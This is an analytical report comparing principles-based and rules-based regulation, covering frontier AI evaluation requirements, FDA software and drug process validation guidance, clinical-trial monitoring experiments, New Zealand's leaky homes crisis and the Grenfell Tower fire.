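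The second step is to decide whether the legislature, the regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards should fill in the detail. The choice depends on who has the expertise and information, who can update the text quickly enough, and whose interests fit the purpose of the requirement. A regulator should be wary of delegating to a standards body that it cannot supervise or overrule.

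Schuett and colleagues apply the method to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. One is model evaluation and red-teaming, which means testing what a model can do and attacking it to find its weaknesses. Under the loosest requirement, developers would have to use adequate methods to test their systems. A tighter one would name evaluations and red-teaming, list the types of capability to look for, and require developers to involve independent testers and take the results into account when deciding whether to deploy. The tightest would prescribe the whole testing regime.

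Schuett and colleagues conclude that this requirement should stay fairly abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities with tools, better prompts or extra training. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and in 2024 there was no established best practice for such tests. The best techniques also differ between models, and a developer's staff know most about which ones work on its own models.

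For reporting, however, Schuett and colleagues favor quite specific rules, which regulators could write without help from a standards body. Their reasons are that governments already know roughly what information they need, that many developers publish model cards (short documents that describe a model), and that companies may want to withhold information to protect their intellectual property. For security controls, they favor a level of specificity somewhere in between.

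Schuett and colleagues give incentives more weight when they discuss reporting than when they discuss evaluations, where they do not mention that a company eager to release a model gains from tests that find few problems. Defenders of fixed rules would say that evaluations are exactly where firms need a rule, but nobody may know how to write a good one. Schuett and colleagues call their method coarse and say they are quite unsure how specific many of the requirements should be.

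### Seven assumptions

Their recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

1. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
6. Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
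7. Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, because they are few and rich.

If one or more of these are wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a more rules-heavy approach might be better. Regulators could then specify the permitted training methods, list capabilities that no model may have, or limit the computing power used to train a model. Such rules might be preferable if officials can describe adequate safety measures, universities or others can improve those measures about as well as companies can, and legal certainty is a key aim.

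Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about incentives could support either rules, because companies might interpret principles to suit themselves, or principles, because companies might game rules. The assumption does support close oversight, but that only works if regulators can assess practices they could not have specified. It is plausible that they can, since criticizing a plan is often easier than writing one. But an assessor who does not know how to draw out a model's abilities may not notice that the company's tests failed to do so. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators ask independent experts for help until they have enough experts of their own. They made these judgments in 2024, and some of the facts behind them, such as how much regulators know, can change quickly.

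In a 2026 article, the law firm Gowling WLG argued that principles work for English solicitors largely because most of them already share a sense of which conduct is acceptable, and that people in a new industry such as AI may not. The firm still thought that principles might be the least bad option.

### Mixing rules and judgment within one requirement

A regulator can also combine rules and judgment, for example by setting a minimum and leaving the rest to the firm. Suppose a factory may decide how long to test its sterilizer software, but must test for at least 60 hours, and an honest risk assessment calls for 150. An honest factory would do 150 hours anyway, but a factory that would have argued for 20 now has to do 60, which is still 90 hours short. The minimum limits the damage from gaming but does not prevent it. Raising it to 150 hours would close the gap, but would waste time at factories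 with simpler software.

International bank rules include a floor that limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. Decker also reports an argument that regulators will always need some prescriptive rules where a failure could be catastrophic, such as at a nuclear plant.

Another way is to publish a deemed-to-satisfy solution but allow alternatives, as New Zealand does for rain. Britain's FSA once let financial firms either follow a published practice or convince the regulator that a different one would achieve the same goal. A published practice can help small firms, which may not be able to afford to develop their own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act also has two routes. Once the European standards exist, developers who meet them will be presumed to comply. Developers can instead submit their systems for conformity testing.

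The legal status of the published method affects how freely firms can take the open route. According to Black, the FSA promised to treat industry guidance it had confirmed as a "shield" and not a "sword". A firm could cite the guidance in its defense, but the regulator would not penalize it for departing from the guidance. A British employer takes a bigger risk by departing from an Approved Code of Practice, because a court can hold the departure against it.

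Regulators can also prescribe the procedure and leave the content to the company, as the American rules on meat and poultry do. For frontier AI, a law could require each developer to write down which capabilities would call for extra safeguards, how it will test for those capabilities and what safeguards it will add. The developer would also have to commit to pausing if it could not add them. It would still choose the capabilities, tests and safeguards.

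An inspector can easily check that such a document exists, but a firm may then treat the document as the goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* criticizes the AI Act on this ground, arguing that its detailed governance and oversight requirements tend to reduce compliance to a yes-or-no question. Black adds that firms design their internal processes to serve their own ends, notably profit.

A principle can also cover gaps in the rules. Black describes how traders in Citigroup's London office used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion of bonds at lower prices. They broke no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen the strategy. In 2005 the FSA still fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits. The FSA relied on just two principles, which required firms to act with due care and manage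 their risks adequately.

### Will the rules ever come?

Critics can object that a regime that starts with principles may never move on to rules. Developers used to discretion will have reason to defend it, and governments may never pay for the expertise that good rules require. Legal procedure can also cause delay. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a US agency would probably have to publish its criteria for certifying AI models for public comment before adopting them, with exceptions including emergencies and military matters.

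American nuclear regulation moved the other way, shifting from specific requirements towards principles from the 1990s onwards. The requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and people also came to see them as too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the regulators initially knew more than industry did because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. In AI, industry knows more than regulators do.

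Supporters of the combined approach want regulators to be able to change the details themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which applies the approach to Britain, calls for a regulator that can adapt its rules as the technology changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise argues that any legal threshold for deciding which AI developers need an audit must be open to change. Such powers allow tighter rules but do not oblige anyone to write them. A legislature could set a deadline for the regulator to write a rule or explain publicly why it has not.

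Principles may also become rules without anyone planning it. Decker cites research suggesting that enforcers convert broad goals into rules to a surprising degree. Black explains that firms want clear limits when they fear punishment, and that officials find it easier to give the same answer each time. For example, the rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, did not specify what proportion of a company's shares had to be available to the public, but people in the market knew that the exchange required at least 10% in practice. When only the regulator knows about such a rule, outsiders cannot criticize it, and the regime loses one of the main advantages of fixed rules.

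### Who would write them?

Companies that develop the early practices may also write the later rules, because they have most of the experts and data and may dominate the standards bodies. In finance, the FSA cut its money laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from a joint industry group, although the old rules had mostly repeated that guidance or the law.

Schuett and colleagues recognize this danger. Where industry dominates a standards body, they would leave more of the drafting to the regulator. The regulator could also keep the power to decide whether meeting a standard counts as complying with the law. For security, it could consult national security experts, who know about threats from foreign states that may be unfamiliar to many companies. These answers are convincing for reporting and security, but less so for evaluations, where the companies have the clearest advantage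 in knowledge. A regulator would need its own skilled staff to judge whether a standard is sound or self-serving.

### When everyone takes the safe route

A deemed-to-satisfy solution can become the only route that anyone uses. *The 'Principles' Paradox* (Schwarcz, 2008) argues that a firm facing unpredictable liability will probably choose the most cautious interpretation of a principle, especially if it is rich enough to be worth suing, and then behave as if bound by a rule. Black notes that consultants can add to the uniformity by selling similar systems to many firms. This does little harm if the published method is good, but if it is bad, every firm makes the same mistake and nobody tries an alternative that might reveal it.

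Firms might also exploit the choice between routes. Decker repeats a warning that a firm could look for a loophole in the published rule and, if the regulator objected, claim it had been following the principle instead.

Schwarcz would counter excessive caution by protecting firms that exercise judgment in good faith. To deal with loopholes, *Making tax law more certain* (Braithwaite, 2003) suggests making the law's principles binding and treating its detailed rules as examples of how they apply, so that a principle would override any rule that conflicted with it. Braithwaite expected this to make the law more certain in complex and changing fields. But a court could still find that a small firm that followed a published example had breached the principle. A large AI developer could bear that risk more easily than a small builder.

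### Where the three views part

Almost any outcome is compatible with the advice that the level of detail should depend on the circumstances. The method of Schuett and colleagues is easier to test, because it gives a verdict on each requirement, with reasons that other people can check. The three views disagree on these questions:

1. Does testing weaken when a regulator cuts the required paperwork, or do firms move the effort to the riskiest items? On the combined view, a floor could prevent the worst cuts.
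2. If a looser regime lets faults through, does anyone notice in time? A regulator who plans to adjust the rules as it learns depends heavily on early warning.
3. Do firms use their freedom to understate risk, and do they do it more when it saves them money?
4. Do assessors with discretion reach the same verdict on the same case, and do they stay independent of the firms they assess? Close oversight is of little use if they do not.
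5. Does writing a safety case help a firm find flaws in its system, or help it hide them?
6. Which requirements for frontier AI can someone already turn into a good rule, and who should write it?

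## Drug and device manufacturing: does testing weaken when paperwork is cut?

Medical device manufacturers use software to control production equipment, inspect parts and track complaints. US law requires them to validate this software, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now advises them to spend less time testing and documenting software whose failure could not endanger a patient. Defenders of judgment expect manufacturers to use the time they save on the riskiest software, while defenders of fixed rules expect them to do less validation overall.

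The advice is in the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The agency finalized it in September 2025 and reissued it on February 3, 2026, a day after new device quality rules based on an international standard took effect. The guidance covers software that firms use to make devices or to run their quality management systems (procedures for controlling production and dealing with problems). It does not cover the software inside a device or the manufacture of drugs. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use any other approach that satisfies the law, but they are still legally required to validate their software by showing that it works.

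### How the software guidance works

The manufacturer first identifies how it intends to use each function of the software. Functions that automate production, inspection or quality records need validation, and so do tools that support them. General business software such as email does not, and holiday-scheduling software probably doesn't either. One program can have several uses. If a factory uses a spreadsheet just to store temperature readings from a curing process, it may only need to assess the vendor and install the program correctly. If it adds a formula that uses those readings to calculate whether the process is working, it may have to validate the formula.

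The manufacturer then rates the risk. A function poses a "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The manufacturer has to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones such as a power cut. Software that controls a sterilizer's temperature would normally be high risk. Later checks can lower the rating. In one FDA example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but as high if the software does that check too.

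The rating then guides the choice of tests. In scripted testing, the tester follows test cases written in advance. In unscripted testing, the tester explores the software freely or tries to provoke the kinds of error that similar software has had. The FDA suggests scripted testing, or a mixture, for high-risk functions and unscripted testing for the rest, but allows exceptions in both cases. Unscripted testing can find faults that the writer of a script did not foresee. In one of the FDA's examples, testers try to break a system for training records, for instance by deleting the log of who changed what.

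Finally, the manufacturer keeps a record of the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems and how it resolved them, and who did the work and when. A high-risk function calls for a detailed report with a result for every test case, while a summary is enough for unscripted tests. The FDA also recommends keeping the software's own logs instead of paper copies and screenshots. Its sample record for a low-risk spreadsheet is about a page long but still describes a fault. A user typed text into a field meant for numbers, so the manufacturer restricted the field and repeated the test.

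### One product, two levels of testing

The first example in Appendix A of the guidance is a program for managing nonconformances, which are products or events that do not meet requirements. The manufacturer buys the program, assesses the vendor and then rates three functions separately.

| Function | What could happen if it fails | High process risk? | Further testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a nonconformance record | The work is delayed, but other procedures keep the faulty product contained | No | Exploratory testing against broad objectives |
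| Capture an electronic signature | The firm may breach record-keeping rules | No | Trial scenarios with users |
| Ask whether products already distributed need correction or removal | A necessary correction or removal never starts | Yes | Detailed script covering possible failures, with repeated runs |

As defenders of judgment predict, the most careful testing goes to the function that could hurt someone. But opening a record counts as not high risk only if staff separate the faulty product, label it and alert their managers, and the example includes no measurement of how often they do. If they missed one faulty product in 20, the rating might be wrong, but the file would not show it.

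The guidance also sets no minimum number of tests or hours, so a firm can save the most money by arguing that a function is not high risk. The FDA writes that its recommendations "correlate to higher-quality outcomes", but cites no study to support this.

### Drug makers: from three batches to continuous evidence

In drug manufacturing, the FDA moved away from a fixed test much earlier, and the new approach called for more evidence. Manufacturers traditionally validated a process by making three good batches in a row. PharmTech's *Is Three Still the Magic Number for Process Validation?* (2011) reported that new FDA guidance no longer gave them a number to meet. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which covers human and animal drugs, including biological products, defines validation as collecting and evaluating data "from the process design stage through commercial production" (quoted in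 PQRI slides, 2015). The manufacturer designs the process, tests whether it can reproduce the product at commercial scale, and keeps checking it during routine production.

Three good batches are weak evidence that a process is reliable. Yang points out in *Process Validation* that they don't establish how likely future batches are to pass. If batches fail independently, a process that spoils one in five will still produce three good ones in a row 51% of the time. Three successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 60% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 good batches in a row, and few manufacturers could make that many before selling any.

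The FDA did drop some tests. According to BioProcess International's *Top 10 Changes in FDA's Process Validation Guidance*, some inspectors had insisted that firms test the full-scale process at the extremes of its operating range. Under the new guidance, firms can skip this if their design studies show that the process stays under control. But under a separate compliance policy, the FDA still expects manufacturers to complete successful initial batches before they start selling.

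The old test was so weak that replacing it with years of production data should improve the chance of finding a bad process. There seems to be no published comparison of defect rates to confirm this. Counting defects before and after 2011 would not be enough, since manufacturers who monitor more batches will also find more faults.

### How to move a risk score below a threshold

Many manufacturers rate a hazard by multiplying scores for its severity and likelihood. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry, revised its guideline on managing quality risks in 2023. The revision, ICH Q9(R1), warns that such scores can be subjective because people perceive hazards differently, and that badly designed scales add to the subjectivity. It asks firms to challenge their assumptions and use relevant data, while accepting that they cannot remove subjectivity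 completely. GMP Publishing's *EMA: New Plans for the EU GMP Guide* reports that European inspectors plan to incorporate the revision into their own guidance on quality systems and validation.

An invented example shows how much room there is for manipulation. A factory scores each fault's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and requires scripted testing if the result is 12 or more. One fault in its filling machine has a severity of 4. Its likelihood is 3 if it occurs in more than one batch in 1,000, and 2 if it is somewhat rarer. The records show three failures in 2,400 batches, or one in 800, so the result is 4 × 3 = 12 and the factory must write test scripts.

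Suppose an engineer decides that one of the failures was the operator's mistake. That leaves two in 2,400, or one in 1,200, and the score falls to 4 × 2 = 8. The engineer could get the same result without excluding any failures by listing sensor failures and valve failures as separate hazards. If two failures were of one kind and one was of the other, each kind would be rarer than one in 1,000 and would score 8. Every statement in the file would be true, but the factory would no longer have to write scripts, even though the machine fails as often as before.

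Multiplying severity by likelihood can also exempt the worst hazards from scripted testing. A fault that could kill, with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2, scores 10 and is exempt, while a fault with a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4 scores 12 and must be tested with a script. Requiring scripts for every fault with a severity of 5 would solve that problem, although an engineer could still argue that a fault's severity was really 4.

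The FDA's software guidance bases the rating on whether a failure is foreseeable rather than how often it will happen, so a manufacturer has less room to lower the rating by underestimating frequency. But the manufacturer can still lower it by claiming that someone will catch the error later.

### Europe's drafts are stricter

European regulators are moving towards more detailed requirements for computer systems in drug factories. In July 2025 they published a draft revision of Annex 11, which covers these systems, and a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. The Annex 11 draft is 19 pages long, up from five, according to Bioprocess Online (2025).

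Neither annex was final in the latest reports. In April 2026, a European Medicines Agency (EMA) official said the drafters still had to review about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 in detail, as Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations*. In August, the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) wrote that Annex 22 was still a draft. Under their work plan, the inspectors aim to finish both in the last quarter of 2026.

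The draft of *Annex 22*, which PIC/S, an international network of drug inspectorates, helped to write, would bar manufacturers from using generative AI, models that keep learning during use, or models that can give different answers to the same input in any critical application that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For the models it allows, a manufacturer must set the passing score before testing and keep the test data away from the staff who train the model. The passing score must be at least as high as that of the process the model replaces. If human inspectors catch 92 of every 100 cracked vials, for example, the model would have to catch at least 92.

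Under the draft, the manufacturer still chooses the measures and should match its work to the risk, so the draft is closer to the combined view than to a pure checklist. The draft also addresses a weakness in the FDA's examples, because a manufacturer that has tested a model less on the grounds that a person will review its output should monitor how well that person performs.

The FDA, by contrast, lists AI among the tools that manufacturers can assess with its risk-based method and does not ban any type of model. Many who commented on the European draft wanted a similar approach, and the EMA planned a workshop for June 2026 to discuss whether such an approach could work for generative AI.

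### What happened when clinical trials cut their checks

The best experiments on reducing checks come from clinical trials. The sponsor, the organization that runs a trial, traditionally sends monitors to each hospital to compare the trial data with patients' medical records. Under risk-adapted monitoring, monitors visit less often and focus on the most important data and on hospitals that seem to have problems.

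In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe ADAMON, an experiment that randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one of these two kinds of monitoring. At the extensively monitored sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient. At the risk-adapted sites, they confirmed that each patient existed and had given consent, but generally checked the other key data for only 20% to 50% of patients. In low-risk trials they did this in a single visit.

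Auditors who did not know which approach each site had received then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They looked for major violations of the rules on consent, eligibility, treatment, measuring results and reporting serious adverse events (grave medical problems during a trial). They did not count violations that monitoring had already corrected. The audits therefore provided an independent count of the remaining faults, which most studies of regulation lack.

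Brosteanu and colleagues had decided in advance that risk-adapted monitoring would count as "non-inferior" if it multiplied the odds of a violation by no more than about 1.8 (0.60 on a log-odds scale). They expected to find violations in about 7% of patients under extensive monitoring, so the margin would have allowed 12% under risk-adapted monitoring. The auditors found violations in 62% of patients overall. At such high rates, the same margin would allow a larger rise, from 60% to about 73%.

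The result was well within the margin. The estimated effect was −0.04, very slightly in favor of risk-adapted monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. Brosteanu and colleagues calculated that extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a major violation by at most 8.2 percentage points. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site as risk-adapted monitoring.

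That is good evidence that the sponsors could cut these checks without leaving many more patients with violations, but weaker evidence that the remaining checks worked. Every group had some monitoring, so the effect of having none was not tested. Neither approach seemed to prevent violations, since patients who joined later at a site did not consistently have fewer of them. Many violations resulted from needlessly complicated trial rules, which monitors could not fix by checking more records.

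Unreported serious adverse events may also have become more common under risk-adapted monitoring. Sites never reported 23 events among 755 audited patients under extensive monitoring, and 50 among 863 under risk-adapted monitoring. These made up 18% of the 128 events reported late or not at all under extensive monitoring, and 31% of the 162 under risk-adapted monitoring. The figures are not adjusted for differences between trials and sites, which may exaggerate the gap or even account for all of it. But the main result could easily have missed a real difference because it counted late reports as violations too, so a monitor who persuaded a hospital to report a forgotten event did a patient some good without improving the hospital's result.

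ADAMON also provides little evidence about what firms do when they can save money by checking less. The researchers trained the monitors, supervised how they followed the plan and paid the extra costs. The sponsors were non-commercial, and the study left out high-risk trials. Even under risk-adapted monitoring, monitors had to confirm every patient's consent. The experiment therefore tested structured judgment that people used in good faith.

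A French experiment called OPTIMON was less encouraging. According to Klatte's doctoral thesis, it randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies and analyzed 759 participants. Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* that it did not demonstrate that risk-adapted monitoring was non-inferior. This does not mean the approach was worse, since a small study may be unable to settle the question.

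Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (Klatte et al., 2021) combined the two experiments and found a risk ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). For every 100 participants with a serious problem under extensive monitoring, there could be between 81 and 133 under the risk-based approach. The reviewers had moderate confidence that the risk-based approach was not inferior.

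### When nobody visits

A large HIV trial called START tested a larger cut in monitoring. All 196 sites had central checks of their data and local checks by their own staff, but only a randomly chosen half also received annual visits from monitors. Cochrane reports major or critical findings for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others.

START counted the problems that people found, while ADAMON's auditors counted the problems that remained. A site can therefore look better in START simply because nobody visited it. Random assignment should have made the true problem rates similar, so the sites without visits probably missed about 40% of the problems that visits would have helped reveal.

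The missed problems may not have mattered much. The visits cost over $2 million and found more breaches of the eligibility and consent rules, but no fraud. Wyman Engen and Huppler Hullsiek (2020) concluded in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* that the visits were of limited value to the trial. Cochrane likewise reports that none of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

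Cutting visits is safer if sponsors can tell which sites need them. In two studies, monitors visited sites that central data had flagged and other sites for comparison. Cochrane combined the results and estimated that visits to flagged sites were 1.83 times as likely to find serious problems, but the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55, so the flags may not have helped at all. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked back at 43 studies monitored with ADAMON's method and found fewer problems in those rated high risk. One possible reason is that researchers plan risky studies more carefully. A high rating may still be right if a problem would do more harm in that study, but it is a poor guide to where monitors will find the most problems.

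### Savings are not evidence about faults

Industry reports often measure time saved or how many firms have adopted a method. Adams, Adelfio and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, report a trade association survey in which 88% of 4,889 trials used at least one risk-based component in 2021. This shows that the approach is popular with companies that run trials, but not that it finds as many faults as conventional monitoring.

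Kondo and colleagues, most of whom worked for a drug company or its trial contractor, reported that lighter checks reduced time on site by 30% in a trial with 67 patients. But their figures for hours per completed patient, 9.67 at the lighter sites and 11.99 at the others, differ by only 19%. The contractor also reduced checks at sites it already knew and rated as low risk, rather than choosing sites at random. After the patients' last visits, monitors checked the data they had skipped and found nothing in the most critical category that needed correcting.

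Savings in one department can also create work for another. In a French study that Cochrane reviewed, checking only the key data gave the data managers more to do and left about 1.5% of the data with errors that a full check would have corrected.

### What would settle the question for factories

The FDA's software guidance has been final for little more than a year, and nobody seems to have published counts of the faults manufacturers found before and after adopting it. Inspection reports will not settle whether testing has weakened, because inspectors have less to criticize when records are shorter, and some cite problems more readily than others.

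In a better test, researchers would plant known faults in copies of production software and randomly assign factory teams to test it with either full scripts or the FDA's method. They would count the serious faults each team found and the hours it spent on each function. If teams using full scripts find 80% of the serious faults and the two methods are equally good, the researchers would need about 250 serious faults in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall to 70% under the FDA's method. They would need more if some teams are much better than others.

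But a team in an experiment isn't under commercial pressure, because it has no product launch to delay. To find out what manufacturers do under that pressure, a regulator could ask outside engineers to rate a random sample of real software functions without seeing the manufacturers' ratings. If the manufacturers' ratings were mostly lower than the engineers', especially where testing would delay a valuable product, that would suggest manufacturers were gaming the ratings.

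The regulator could also trace faults found after a product goes on sale to the functions that caused them and check how the manufacturer had rated each function's risk. It would need to know how many functions had each rating to compare fault rates. If 900 of 1,000 functions are rated low risk and cause 30 serious faults, while the other 100 are rated high risk and cause 10, most of the faults come from the low-risk group even though high-risk functions are three times as likely to cause one.

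## Building codes: are failures noticed in time?

A wall can leak for years before anyone sees the damage, and a wall that would spread a fire looks like any other until a fire starts. A building regulator that gives up fixed rules therefore needs a way to learn which of its approvals were wrong, preferably before builders repeat the mistake thousands of times. New Zealand and England both learned too late. Hardly anyone in New Zealand was collecting the evidence, while officials in England had it but did not act on it.

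### New Zealand's leaky homes

The Building Act 1991 replaced New Zealand's prescriptive codes with a performance-based code, which came into force in January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the main aim was to let builders innovate. They could still follow the old standards, but they could also propose an "alternative solution", which the council had to judge by comparing it with approved documents, looking at tests or asking experts. The Act also let private certifiers compete with councils to approve and inspect buildings.

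From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses with balconies and no eaves became popular in New Zealand. Builders covered them in a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene, often without a drained cavity behind it. From 1995 they also often used untreated timber for the frame. Much of the country's heavy rain comes with wind, which drove water into cracks and badly sealed joints. Without a cavity the water could not drain, so the frame stayed wet and rotted.

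*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) describes how the failure developed gradually through several separate decisions. Cladding and timber changed at different times and for different reasons, and each change removed one of the defenses that had kept older houses sound. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) notes that a 1995 revision of the national standard for timber treatment allowed builders to use untreated pine. The people who wrote the standard therefore share responsibility for the failure with the builders and councils who used their own judgment.

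*Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford, 2011) found that the people who had to judge the new designs lacked the necessary expertise, that apparently nobody had formally assessed the risks of the new cladding, and that nobody had a robust system for monitoring how it performed. Each council administered the code separately. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation* (Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley) argues that this left feedback between councils weak, and that it was unclear who was responsible for analyzing failures. A builder who found a leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting the whole design.

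The Building Industry Authority, which oversaw the system nationally, did not appoint an inquiry until February 2002. The inquiry found that councils had approved plans with too little detail about keeping water out, and had certified some buildings before finishing the inspections. Builders told the inquiry that drainage and proper flashings, the strips that seal joints against water, would have added little to the cost of a house.

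Some failures took far longer to discover. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000. Private inspectors acting for the council missed defects such as incorrectly installed flashings, and the extent of the problem emerged only in 2024. One unit had sold for NZ$850,000, but the next sale was for about NZ$420,000. The owners could not sue, because the law bars claims more than ten years after the faulty work.

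A small survey could have given a much earlier warning. If one in ten houses of the new type had been letting water into its frame, inspectors who put moisture probes into the walls of 50 such houses, chosen at random, would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one wet frame, and would have found five on average. A survey of houses finished in 1995, done after two winters, would have produced results more than four years before the inquiry began. A national body would have had to run it, since a single council might have had only a few of these houses and no reason to open up their walls.

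### Was the reform worth its cost?

The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had problems keeping out water. Its consensus forecast was 42,000 homes, which would cost NZ$11.3 billion to repair in 2008 prices. That figure covers all the leaks, so it has to be recalculated to answer Layton's question of how much worse off the country was than it would have been under the old rules.

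| Step | Result (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Start with PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices, since building prices had risen 102% | 5.6 |
| Spread the repairs evenly over 1993–2020 and discount them to 1991 at 8% a year | 1.9 |
| Leave out the first three of 13 years of failures, on the assumption that the old rules would have allowed those too | 1.46 |
| Remove sales tax, which moves money to the government but does not use anything up | 1.30 |
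| Add 10% for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

Discounting makes the biggest difference. At 8% a year, NZ$100 spent on repairs in 2020 counts as only NZ$9.94 in 1991.

Layton then compared the NZ$1.43 billion with the NZ$77.44 billion of building work done from 1993 to 2005, also in 1991 prices. If the freedom to innovate produced gains of more than about 1.8% of that amount, the reform could have left the country better off. Layton calls the calculations rough, and they leave out the harm to residents' health. Layton also does not excuse the failure.

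The break-even gain of 1.8% is probably too low. Layton discounted the repairs to 1991 but not the building work, so the two totals are not comparable. If the building work is discounted in the same way, and was spread evenly over the 13 years, the break-even gain is about 3.5%. The break-even gain also depends on how many homes leaked. The NZ Herald reports an estimate by Peter Dyer of at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion, about four times PwC's figure, which would raise the break-even gain roughly in proportion. Layton found the actual gain from innovation hard to quantify, so the calculation doesn't show whether the reform broke even.

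Layton leaves out three years of failures on the strength of an opinion from Peter May, who studied the crisis in 2003. May thought the old prescriptive regime would have had the same problem, but that officials "very likely would have" identified and dealt with it before it became a crisis. May noted that new materials had also caused moisture problems in British Columbia and the United States, under quite different regimes. That is good evidence that prescriptive rules can let leaky walls through, but it does little to show that officials would have caught them sooner. The three-year delay is Layton's own assumption. If officials under the old regime would have taken six years to react, the estimated cost of the reform falls to about NZ$1 billion.

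### Changing who pays and who inspects

New Zealand made its building law somewhat more prescriptive in 2004, and its published rules for keeping rain out now require a cavity behind many kinds of cladding. The government is also changing who pays for defects and who checks the work.

Under current New Zealand law, an owner can recover the full cost of a defect from anyone who shares the blame for it. Builders often go out of business, so councils have tended to pay. The New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* would make each party pay only its own share. If a repair cost NZ$200,000 and a court blamed the council for 20% of it and a bankrupt builder for the rest, the council would pay the full amount under current law but NZ$40,000 under the bill. To protect owners, the bill would require a warranty for most larger residential jobs, covering defective work for at least one year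 and structural defects for at least ten. Architects and engineers would need professional insurance.

Councils would then have less reason to look for faults, but insurers would have more. An insurer that handles claims from all over the country might also notice a pattern that individual councils miss, as long as the warranty lasts until the damage appears. A slow leak might become visible only after the first year, and the owner would then have to show that the damage was structural. The bill would also let the government suspend the insurance requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became scarce or too expensive. Insurers might withdraw because they had noticed a serious defect, so the government should investigate why they withdrew before suspending the requirements.

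DLA Piper (2026) notes that the government and the Law Commission rejected a broader version of this liability reform in 2014. A parliamentary committee is due to report on the current bill by December 29, 2026. The liability and warranty rules would start a year after the bill becomes law.

Since September 7, 2026, experienced plumbers and drainlayers in New Zealand have been able to apply to certify a range of their own work without waiting for a council inspection. The government's *Self-certification scheme unblocks pipeline for plumbers and drainlayers* (2026) reports more than 60 approvals in the first week and estimates savings of up to NZ$1,600 per build. A licensing board can audit the participants. The government plans a separate law to let some builders certify entire builds, according to MBIE's Cabinet paper *Building Amendment Bill*.

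There are no results yet on defects. If a hidden plumbing fault costs NZ$50,000 to repair, one extra fault in every 31 builds would cancel out the NZ$1,600 saved per build. Detecting such an increase requires inspecting a random sample of self-certified work, because audits prompted by complaints would miss faults that nobody has noticed. The University of Auckland's *National consent before self-certification* (2024) proposed independent, randomized inspections for this purpose.

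The government's existing targets do not measure whether inspectors notice defects. In the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026) to a builders' conference, the construction minister praised councils for completing 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days. That figure shows how long builders waited, but an inspection can meet the target even if the inspector overlooks a missing flashing.

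### Grenfell Tower and the Class 0 rating

On June 14, 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, explained how a refurbishment had covered the tower in combustible panels and insulation even though the law required safe walls.

England's building regulations, like New Zealand's code, state the results a building must achieve. Functional requirement B4 says that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", taking account of the building's height, use and position. The government publishes guidance on meeting this requirement in Approved Document B. Following the guidance did not guarantee compliance, but the Inquiry found that many people in the industry treated it as if it did.

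The guidance for tall buildings accepted outer surfaces rated Class 0. A product could earn this rating in small laboratory tests of how flame spreads over its surface and how much heat it adds to a fire. Grenfell's panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminum. The aluminum can shield the plastic in a small test, but in a real fire the plastic can melt, run out and burn. A panel with a Class 0 surface could therefore still carry fire up a building.

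The Inquiry found that officials knew long before the fire that Class 0 was unsuitable for this purpose. In 2001, panels with the same kind of core burned violently in a large test for the government. The government kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in the guidance. The official with day-to-day responsibility for the guidance had too little supervision and did not alert senior colleagues to the risks. The Inquiry also blamed the government's drive to cut regulation, which had led the department to ignore or delay even matters of life and death.

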